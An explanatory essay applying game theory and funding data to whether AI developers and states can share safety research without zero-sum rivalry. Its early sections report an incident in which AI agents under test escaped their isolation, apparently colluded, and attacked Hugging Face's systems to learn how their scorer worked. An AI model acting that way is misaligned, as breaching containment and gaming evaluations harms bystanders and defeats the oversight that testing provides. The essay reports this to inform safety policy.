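# Whether AI developers and states can share safety benefits without zero-sum competition

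## What are safety benefits, and what would it mean to share them?

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. The companies that build advanced AI compete for customers and staff and to be first, and their governments compete for power. But an accident with an advanced system can hurt people far from the company that caused it, so one developer's safety work may also protect its rivals. Whether rivals can share this work depends first on which safety benefit they want to share.

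### Three kinds of benefit

People use "safety benefits" to mean a lower risk of an accident that would hurt everyone, the private advantages a developer gets from safe products, or sometimes the wealth AI produces.

Lower risk is close to what economists call a public good, which one party can use without leaving less for others and cannot easily stop others from using. If a developer makes a catastrophic failure less likely, its competitors are safer too, and so are countries with no AI industry. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI, drawing on experience with climate change, nuclear safety and global health. Everyone can benefit at once, but not equally. A country that runs its hospitals and power grid on AI has more to lose from a failure than one that does not, and a company that doesn't believe in the danger will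 pay little to remove it.

An incident in July 2026 was a small example of how one developer's failure can affect others. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate while OpenAI was testing their hacking skill, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

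The July attack did little economic harm, but the clean-up fell to a bystander, Hugging Face, rather than to the developer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and outside forensic specialists. Such costs are part of the hazard externality, the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, thinks the whole industry should take the incident personally. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for slower growth in AI capability, reports similar but milder incidents at other companies, including Anthropic. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, though this is one executive's forecast.

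Developers can also profit from making their products safe. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the standard reasons. Buyers will pay more for a product they trust, and an unsafe one can damage a company's reputation or lead to lawsuits or stricter regulation. There is some evidence of this in the AI market. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that customers of the software company Salesforce, especially in finance and health care, pushed it toward Anthropic's model because they thought it was more secure. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), Anthropic's warnings also attract engineers, safety researchers and investors.

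It is harder to tell how much safety helps sales. Kahn also attributes Anthropic's success with business customers largely to better performance, especially at writing code. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told students that "it's actually really good for business to be safe", but she also admitted, in The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*, that it is uncomfortable to make customers wait for a release. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted her brother Dario as saying that safety work makes the commercial pressure on Anthropic even harder. Askell and colleagues suggest that the market may pay too little for safety because most buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and people outside the sale who may be harmed by a failure pay nothing.

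Most of these private advantages come at a rival's expense. A contract that goes to Anthropic does not go to OpenAI, and a researcher can hold only one full-time job. Reputation is only partly like this, because public trust in AI helps every seller, but only one can be known as the safest. The same technique can therefore protect everyone and give its owner a competitive advantage. If the owner publishes it, the technique protects more people, but the owner loses some of that advantage.

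The wealth that AI produces is a safety benefit in a looser sense. It matters here because an accident could destroy it, and because a party that gives up speed for safety may want some of it in return. The sums are large. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Growth in total wealth can leave everyone richer, but each dollar still goes to someone, such as an investor, a customer or a treasury, so the parties have to divide the wealth however much there is.

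### What developers and states can share

AI developers and states share safety benefits by providing findings, test methods, incident reports, staff, computing power or money, because nobody can transfer lower risk directly.

Findings, test methods and incident reports are information, so whoever shares them still has them. An explanation of why a certain kind of training makes models deceptive is as useful to the tenth laboratory as to the first. It may also help that laboratory build a stronger model, a side effect known as capability spillover. Test methods can also become less useful once they are public. METR found that in OpenAI's July test, the agents used the published paper about the test to guess, wrongly, how the scorer would check their work.

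Incident reports are most useful when they come early and identify the cause. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on July 16 without knowing whose agents were behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, as The Record reports in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Until then, other developers could prepare for a similar attack but had no particular reason to look for the same fault in their own tests. METR wants much fuller reports. According to The Decoder, its questions include which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the misbehavior can be traced to particular training runs. Answering them may expose trade secrets. OpenAI kept the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR acknowledges that its findings could make other developers less willing to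 give investigators access.

Staff, computing power and money are different, because sharing them leaves the giver with less. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices that they could not spend on other work. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for running AI models. Giving away computing power is a real sacrifice because the industry is short of it. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. The most generous offer on record came in 2018, when OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with suitable values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. Askell and colleagues, who then worked at OpenAI, cite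 the promise as a way to avoid a harmful race.

### Contests, dilemmas and stag hunts

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps distinguish the situations in which such sharing might take place. In the tables below, developers A and B choose at the same time, with no binding agreement. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented for illustration.

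Suppose first that the two compete for a single prize, such as market leadership, and care about nothing else. Each can keep its pace or rush. A payoff of zero means an even chance of winning.

| | B keeps its pace | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its pace | 0, 0 | −2, 2 |
| A rushes | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

This pure contest is zero-sum, meaning that one developer's gain is the other's loss and the numbers in every cell add up to zero. Each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush, and neither would gain by changing its own choice alone, which makes this outcome a Nash equilibrium. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumed that each player acts without collaborating or communicating with the others. In a pure contest, the two developers have nothing to negotiate about, because no cell is better for both than another.

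Now add a danger that hurts both. Each developer can test its model thoroughly or cut the testing short to get ahead.

| | B tests | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cuts testing | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game is now positive-sum, meaning that some outcome leaves all parties better off than another. Both A and B prefer 3 each to 1 each, but they still end up with 1 each because cutting is better for A whatever B does. By cutting, A gets 4 instead of 3 if B tests, and 1 instead of 0 if B cuts. The same reasoning applies to B. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of its four payoffs, from highest to lowest: exploiting a cooperative partner (4 here), mutual cooperation (3), mutual defection (1), and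 being the only one to cooperate (0).

The equilibrium poorly predicts what people do when they play repeatedly. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and they did not settle into constant defection. When players expect another round, they can reward or punish each other's previous moves. Askell and colleagues add that real developers can vary how much they test, and may not be able to tell whether a rival has kept its word.

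The dilemma becomes a different game if the reward for cutting testing while the rival tests falls from 4 to 2. This could happen if customers leave, courts award damages, or the careless developer suffers from its own accident.

| | B tests | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A cuts testing | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best to cooperate if it expects the other to. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. The game has two Nash equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice, one where both test and one where both cut. Which one the developers reach depends on trust. Let p be the probability A assigns to B testing. A's average payoff is then 3p from testing and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from cutting, so testing is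 better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, testing brings 3p and cutting brings 3p + 1, so cutting is better however much A trusts B.

It is unclear whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they note that latecomers in other industries have often done better than pioneers. If being first is worth less than developers believe, their situation may be closer to a stag hunt than they think. Companies' statements about themselves don't settle the question. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's investor prospectus, thezvi concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Those preferences fit a stag hunt, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to claim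 them and then break its word.

Parties can disagree about the terms of cooperation even when it would leave them all better off. For example, a joint testing program might cost 4 and lower risk by an amount worth 5 to each of two developers, A and B. If they split the cost, each comes out 3 ahead. If A pays for everything, A comes out 1 ahead and B 5 ahead; if B pays, the numbers are reversed. Both developers would prefer any of these arrangements to having no program, but dividing the cost is zero-sum because whatever one developer saves, the other must pay.

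The dispute can also stop the program from going ahead. If B values the lower risk at only 1, splitting the cost evenly leaves B worse off by 1, so B refuses, even though the program costs 4 and is worth 6 in total. B gains from joining only if A covers more than 3 of the 4. Askell and colleagues make the general point in a footnote that when cooperation raises the total but leaves one party worse off, it becomes more likely if the parties can bargain and redistribute the gains.

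Absolute and relative gains are easy to confuse in such bargaining. A party's absolute gain is how much better off it is than before. Its relative gain is how much its position improves compared with a rival's. If A gains 1 and B gains 5, both have gained absolutely, but only B has gained relatively.

### The parties in December 2026

There are more players than A and B. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, and three companies lead in the United States: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as other American model makers. The Chinese field is far more dispersed. It includes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, as well as large companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, and newcomers arrive quickly. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released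 its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026 and by the end of the month had one of the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. An agreement among the three leading American companies would cover most of the American frontier, but an agreement among three Chinese companies could leave out the one that leads the following year.

Chinese developers are currently behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the gap at up to nine months and reports that, on an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. As recently as March, the American lead on another measure was just 2.7%, according to The News International's *US China AI gap hits near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Because the ranking changes this fast, no developer can be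 very sure where it will stand when an agreement takes effect.

The benefits also cross national borders. Hugging Face first tried commercial models to analyze the July attack, which resulted from an American developer's accident. The models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download and run, to help it respond to the attack.

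The United States and China both want to lead in AI, and both would suffer from a serious accident. The US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, while China's government is a major funder of AI. In late 2025, Kahn found that senior White House figures, including Vice President JD Vance, worried that safety efforts would hamper the United States in its competition with China. Governments also decide what companies may do together. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination between developers are legally difficult and need government support.

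Most other states have no frontier developer. They could be harmed by an accident, but they have no model of their own to slow down or test more carefully, and most of the revenue from leading models goes to companies abroad. Some have a stake because they host data centers. Data centers elsewhere in Asia have rented capacity to Chinese developers, and Tom's Hardware reports that the region has had more computing power than it can use since the American rules tightened.

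## How are the costs and gains of safety research divided?

For the most part, each developer, government and foundation decides alone how much safety research to pay for, and anyone who can use the results benefits, including those who paid nothing. As a result, some research never happens even though the group as a whole would gain more from it than it costs. The parties can do better by agreeing in advance who pays and who gains, but then they have to bargain over the terms.

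### Free-riding

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a research project costs 10 and is worth 6 to each of three developers, A, B and C. Together they would gain 18, well over the cost. But a developer that pays for the project alone spends 10 to get 6, so none of them starts it.

If the three developers split the cost of 10 evenly, each pays 3.3 for a benefit worth 6, a net gain of 2.7. A would still prefer that B and C pay 5 each, which would leave them a net gain of only 1 while A got its 6 for nothing. Economists call this free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. With a single project at a fixed price, the developers can prevent this through conditional pledges, in which each promises to pay 3.3 if the other two do the same. No developer gains by backing out, because the project would collapse and it would lose 6 to save 3.3.

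Most research comes in many pieces, so one missing contribution does not stop the rest. Suppose three developers each have a safety project that costs 10 to run and is worth 6 to each of them. If all three go ahead, each spends 10, gets 18 and comes out 8 ahead. If A cancels its project, it still gets 12 from the other two and spends nothing, while B and C come out only 2 ahead. Whatever the others do, canceling saves a developer 10 and loses it 6 in benefits. In this three-player prisoner's dilemma, all three therefore cancel, and each ends up with 0 instead of 8.

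*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) starts from the observation that, in practice, people free-ride far less than the traditional theory predicts. One explanation it offers is that contributions do not always add together the way they do in these examples.

### When the best or the weakest effort counts

Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two other rules. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when a community needs to win a single prize that any member might win. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts, as when each member looks after one link of a chain. The table applies the three rules to developers with efforts of 6, 3 and 1.

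| Rule | Protection everyone gets | Whose extra effort raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | Anyone's |
| Best-shot | 6 | A's, or that of a developer that overtakes A |
| Weakest-link | 1 | C's |

Hirshleifer showed that, compared with the sum rule, the shortfall is usually much smaller under the weakest-link rule and larger under the best-shot rule. Under best-shot, B and C stop once A has done more, because their effort is wasted, and if each developer waits for another to do the work, it may not get done at all. Under weakest-link, a developer that does less reduces its own protection along with everyone else's. Suppose a unit of effort costs 1 and a unit of protection is worth 2 to each developer. If all three put in 6 units, each spends 6 and gets protection worth 12. If C then cuts its effort to 1, its net gain falls from 6 to 1. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, in which players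 moved one after another, strongly confirmed these predictions. Hirshleifer also thought the weakest-link rule could explain why people act so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

Safety knowledge mostly follows the sum and best-shot rules. Each test of a model and each report of a failure adds a little to what developers know. A reliable method for keeping a powerful system honest would be more like a best shot, because only one laboratory would have to find it and the others could copy it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* fits this view. It explains a grant for outside research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Since nobody knows which approaches will last, the company wants to support work that does not depend on the same assumptions as its own. If twenty independent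 approaches each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, but it may be little better than 5% if they all depend on the same assumption.

Safe practice is closer to the weakest-link rule, because the least careful developer can still set the risk after a finding has reached every laboratory in the world. Developers have to apply the finding, which can mean paying for extra computing power, isolating a test properly or holding back a model that fails. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, better isolation at Anthropic or Google would not have helped.

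The weakest-link rule, under which the least careful developer sets the risk, is only an approximation. It holds exactly only if a single failure can do all the damage. When accidents are smaller, their harm adds up, so every developer's care matters. The rule also applies only to developers whose models are powerful enough to cause the harm, and that group grows as other companies catch up.

Hirshleifer's result is also less reassuring for AI than it looks, because it relies on the weakest member caring about the protection. If C does not believe in the danger and values a unit of protection at 0.5, it will not spend 1 to get it, and A and B gain nothing from their own efforts. A and B can get around this by paying C. Each of them gains 2 per unit and spends 1 on its own effort, so together they can easily afford the extra 0.5 that C needs. Even if all three care equally, they can get stuck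 at a low level of effort, as in a stag hunt, because raising one's own effort is pointless unless the others raise theirs.

### Why the largest members pay more

The examples so far have mostly treated the developers as equals. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) studied groups of unequal members, such as NATO and the United Nations. It concluded that such groups spend too little on their common purpose and that the larger members pay more than their proportional share.

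Suppose A is a large developer that values a project at 12, while B and C value it at 3 each. The project costs 10. A pays for it alone because it still comes out 2 ahead, and B and C benefit without paying. A thus receives two thirds of the benefit and bears all of the cost. Now suppose a second project also costs 10 but is worth 8 to A and 2 each to B and C. The project is worth 12 to the group, but no one funds it because A will not spend 10 to get 8, and B and C have even less reason to pay.

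NATO's figures from 1964 roughly fit the theory. According to the University of Georgia's *International Alliances*, a set of course notes, the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defense, Germany 5.5% and Denmark 3.3%. But Turkey, with a smaller economy than Denmark's, spent 5.8%. Members contribute more when some of the benefit is theirs alone, and Turkey's army mainly protected Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union.

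For AI safety, a large member is one with a lot to lose from an accident or a lot to gain from preventing one. A leading developer might pay for research that also protects smaller rivals, because the research is worth the price to the leader alone, but it might not fund enough of it.

### Three ways to divide a gain

If the parties want more research than they would each pay for alone, they have to agree on how to divide the costs and gains. *Designing institutions for global security* (Gupta, 2012) argues that the study of alliances would benefit from bargaining theory. The Nash bargaining solution, the Shapley value and the core, all from game theory, are especially useful here.

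The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, starts from what each party would get if the talks failed. It chooses the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over that fallback. Suppose A and B can make 100 together and nothing apart. Each would get 50, because 50 × 50 is 2,500, while a 60–40 split gives only 2,400. If A could make 20 alone, cooperation would add only 80. A would get its 20 plus half of the 80, or 60, and B would get 40. A party with a better fallback therefore gets a larger share, even if it contributes nothing more to the joint work.

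Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It wastes none of the available gains and treats identical parties identically. Its result also stays the same if a party measures its gains in different units, or if an option that the parties would not have chosen is removed.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, gives each party the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, are considering a joint safety program. Any one of them alone would produce nothing. A and B together would produce benefits worth 60, A and C 40, B and C 20, and all three 100.

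| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 43.3 | 33.3 | 23.3 |

A gets the most because it adds the most to the partnerships it joins. The Nash bargaining solution would give each developer 33.3, because each would get zero without an agreement and the solution doesn't account for what two developers could achieve without the third.

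The core is the set of all divisions that no party or group could improve on by leaving. In this example, A and B must together get at least 60, A and C at least 40, and B and C at least 20. The Shapley shares are in the core because they give these pairs 76.7, 66.7 and 56.7. A division of 60, 40 and 0 is also in the core, though it leaves C with nothing. The core only shows which divisions would be stable, and some of them are very unequal. It can also be empty. If each pair could make 80 on its own, each pair would have to get at least 80. Adding these three minimums gives 240 and counts each developer twice, so the total would have to be at least 120, which is more than the 100 available.

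All of this assumes that a party that stays out gets only what it can produce alone. In safety research, outsiders usually get more than that, because they can read what the others publish and are safer when the others are careful. Suppose C would receive 30 from such spillovers if A and B worked together without it. C would then refuse its Shapley share of 23.3. A and B would not give C more than 40, because they can make 60 without it. All three will therefore take part only if C's share is between 30 and 40. If A and B act as a single party when bargaining with C, the Nash solution gives C 35.

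C's share has gone up although its contribution has not, and A and B bear the difference. They could threaten to abandon the program unless C accepts less, but C has little reason to believe them, because they would lose 60 by doing so. They could also keep their findings private. C would then have less reason to stay out, but if it stayed out anyway, it would be less safe, and its accidents could hurt A and B.

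Sometimes it is better to let C stay out. If the spillovers were worth 41 to C, the total for all three would be 101 with C outside and 100 with C inside. It is worse if every developer can free-ride. If each could get 34 by staying out while the other two continued, the three would need a total of 102 to stay in. The program would still be worth more with all three than with any two, but no division of the 100 would keep all three in. Proposals to offer outsiders money or access to AI systems are meant to make joining more attractive than free-riding.

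### Agreeing on a deal

Even when many divisions would work, the parties may not agree on one. Any division of the full 100 lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that agreeing on one such deal was the main difficulty in international communications. States mostly agreed on which outcomes to avoid, but fought over which of the better ones to choose.

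Krasner compared several areas of communications. Allocating radio frequencies caused little conflict before the 1970s because states mainly wanted to avoid interfering with one another. Later, new technologies changed states' interests and relative power, and states began to dispute how the frequencies should be divided. Their bargaining power largely decided the results. In radio broadcasting and in remote sensing, the observation of the Earth from a distance, power was very unequal and states disagreed on basic principles. No common rules emerged in these two areas, and the stronger states acted as they chose.

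Krasner concluded that scholars had paid too much attention to information and monitoring and too little to power. He still thought institutions were useful, since all the parties to these disputes would have been worse off without common rules.

Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states usually face two problems in sequence, rather than just one: they must agree on terms and then keep one another from cheating. Scholars who wrote about cheating had stressed that cooperation is easier when states care about the future, because a state that expects to deal with its partner for years has more to lose if the partner retaliates. Fearon agreed, but added that a long future also gives states more to gain from winning the dispute over terms.

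In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. One deal is better for state 1 and the other for state 2, but both states prefer either deal to none. Each state holds out until one of them gives in. They then begin to cooperate, and if either cheats, cooperation ends for good. Let x be what state 1 gets each year under its preferred deal and y what it gets under the other. State 2 gets the rest of a total of 1. While they hold out, the states lose c₁ and c₂ a year. They discount the future at a rate r, so a low r means that they care a lot about later years. If neither gives in at once, the average delay is

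(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

If the deals are 60–40 and 40–60 and each state loses 0.1 a year without an agreement, the average delay is two years at a discount rate of 10% a year, four years at 5%, and ten years at 2%. Patient states hold out longer because they give more weight to the better deal's future benefits relative to the losses from waiting. If each state instead lost 0.5 a year, the delay at 5% would fall to about two years.

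In the same model, a deal is easier to enforce if the parties care about the future, can detect cheating quickly and would lose a lot if cooperation broke down. Between equally powerful states, even splits are also easier to enforce than lopsided ones, because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat. If states expect cheating to ruin any deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously and may quickly sign one they don't intend to keep. An easy negotiation is therefore not necessarily a good sign.

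Fearon thought this could help explain the early Cold War arms competition, but it is less clear how well his model fits AI safety research. The model allows only two deals, with no compromise between them, and Fearon acknowledged that most things states bargain over can be divided in many more ways. Research money can be divided this way, but it is harder to compromise over whose test becomes the standard or which country hosts a joint laboratory. A government that expects AI to shape the balance of power for decades has a strong reason to hold out over such terms, but delay does more harm as the danger grows.

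### Who paid in 2025 and 2026

Developers do some of the research themselves. OpenAI says it spends heavily on alignment and safety, and argues that laboratories like it are best placed to do work that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power. It also gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) for independent research in February 2026.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in credits for their models to support British work on biological threats, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The sum is much larger, but it is for defending against disease and biological weapons rather than for alignment research. The credits may also cost the companies less than their face value, because the usual price includes a profit on top of the cost of computing time.

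The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and funds research. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year and the equivalent American agency's at $10 million. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant, the British budget is almost nine times as large. In October 2026, after security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

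This runs against Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, which implies that the United States should be paying for the smaller countries, since it has a much larger economy and is home to the leading developers. One explanation is that the comparison covers only one agency in each country and no private research, so it leaves out much of what Americans pay. Another is that Britain gets a benefit that other countries don't share. *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute's page about its research fund, lists priority access to top models among the advantages of working at the institute. Such access gives Britain a reason to pay even though other countries can also use the institute's findings.

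Foundations pay for much smaller programs, though these matter a lot to independent researchers. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the largest charitable funder in the field. It spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025). It is also Transformer's main funder. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving was supporting Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

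Redwood took part in the investigation of OpenAI's July incident, so a foundation was helping to support people who examined a commercial developer's accident. Stan also reports that Coefficient Giving's next $40 billion a year depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings. Coefficient Giving supports many other causes, so only part of this money would go to AI safety. But a major funder of independent safety work would have more to give when AI companies were worth more. This could help pay for a larger public good, though it also gives the funder a financial reason to want the companies to do well.

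### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is a fund in which governments, companies and foundations pool money for alignment research. The AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the money added since the launch.

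According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the other backers besides the British institute include public bodies from Canada and Australia, three companies (Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic) and several charitable funds. Some contributions are in kind, including up to £5 million in cloud computing credits offered by Amazon, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organization that also contributes.

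Google is not on the list, but it can use whatever the fund's researchers publish without having paid for it, as can Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer. It would be unfair to call Google simply a free-rider, though, because a Google DeepMind scientist sits on the project's advisory board and Google does safety research of its own.

The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and chose 60, an average of about £450,000 per project. The projects range from mathematics to economics. One group, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, is studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. Another, at Stanford, is trying to make the results of training more predictable. Spreading the money across many fields makes sense when one good idea could help everyone.

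The fund's £27 million (about $36 million) is small for the industry. It is roughly the size of Redwood's grant and less than half a day of Anthropic's revenue, which averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. The fund refutes the strongest version of the free-rider argument, that rivals would contribute almost nothing to a public good, but they may still contribute too little.

The contributors have kept some control over their money. CIFAR says Canada's contribution of up to $1 million is specifically for Canadian research. This gives Canada a benefit of its own, and so a better reason to pay, but it also means the money cannot go to the best proposal if that proposal is not for Canadian research. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI, however, joined after the reviews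 had begun, and says it did not influence the selection and that its grant paid for more of the projects reviewers had already approved.

Under the rules in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), researchers own the results of their work, and the fund gets a worldwide, royalty-free license that it can pass on to others. The fund could therefore let a competing developer use a technique even if the researcher's own institution would rather sell it. But the rules do not guarantee publication, and a license is of little use to developers that have never heard of the technique. The institute decides on limits to publication case by case. Commercial companies can receive equity investment instead of a grant, and their investors may want to keep sensitive information private.

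The contributors also have not committed to a permanent arrangement. In February 2026, the institute promised a second round of applications that summer. It now says on its website that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

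## Can safety work be shared without making a rival stronger?

How much a developer or state loses by sharing safety work with a rival depends on what it shares. A standard form for reporting accidents reveals very little, while a new training method may improve capability as much as safety.

### How an advantage leaks

The standard example of capability spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. This makes the first model more likely to do what people want and less likely to produce harmful answers. It also makes the model a better product, so a developer that shared this method with a rival would make the rival both safer and more competitive.

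A disclosure can help a rival by revealing how a system is built or protected. A full accident report might describe a company's training methods or the layout of its network. States have other secrets to protect. A joint study of how AI could attack power grids, for example, would need details of the grids' weak points.

Joint projects create opportunities for spying and sabotage. An inspector who visits a data center to count its chips may learn how the building is guarded, and a partner who helps write shared software can hide a flaw in it. Even access to a finished model can help a rival build its own, because anyone who can question a model can use its answers to train another one.

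Suppose developer A has a technique that would make its rival B's models safer. With invented numbers, sharing it would benefit A by 5 because B's models would be safer, but harm A by 7 because B would become a stronger competitor, so A keeps it to itself. If A can leave out the training details and share a version that benefits it by 4 and harms it by 1, it gains 3 by sharing, even though that version protects it less than the full one.

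### Which areas of research leak least

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of research by how much cooperation in each would expose a state to four risks. Cooperation might advance AI capability everywhere, help a rival's capability more than the state's own, reveal sensitive information about other strategic technologies, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

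A shared technique can advance everyone's AI capability without helping a rival catch up. Suppose state A's capability is 10 and state B's is 6. If one technique adds 2 to each, A keeps its lead of 4. If another adds 1 to A and 3 to B, A's lead falls to 2. A state that cares only about staying ahead would object only to the second. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would object to both, and might not want A to develop either one, even in secret.

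The four areas are verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification research looks for ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are agreed procedures and standards, including a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Bucknall and colleagues rate the risks as follows.

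| Area | Advances capability everywhere | Helps a rival's capability more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

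Sharing protocols is the least likely to strengthen a rival, because writing them mostly means agreeing on things all sides already know. They still carry some risk, since states and companies have used international standards to promote their own interests.

Verification carries little risk of making a rival's AI more capable, because confirming a claim about a model does not improve the model. It can also reveal less than an open-ended investigation. Finding out what data a rival used to train its model would expose a secret, but confirming that it used a dataset both sides already know would not. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's territory to observe military activity, limits what they learn in a similar way. The aircraft may carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, and the observed country can inspect the sensors before the flight.

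The main danger in developing verification tools together is that one side may build in a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to look for flaws. They also see an advantage in working together, because each side is more likely to trust a tool it helped to build.

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and they leave out the benefits of cooperation, which Bucknall and colleagues did not try to compare. Sharing protocols leaks little, partly because little in them is new, so they would not much help a rival that doesn't know how to make its models safe. New methods for training safer models might help such a rival more, but these are not among the four areas.

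RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also supports risk management protocols and incident reporting, but more cautiously suggests that the United States may be safer avoiding technical cooperation with China altogether. That would rule out much joint research on verification. The case for exempting this research depends on the verification method, because building a monitoring device into a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, while some proposed devices would work without it.

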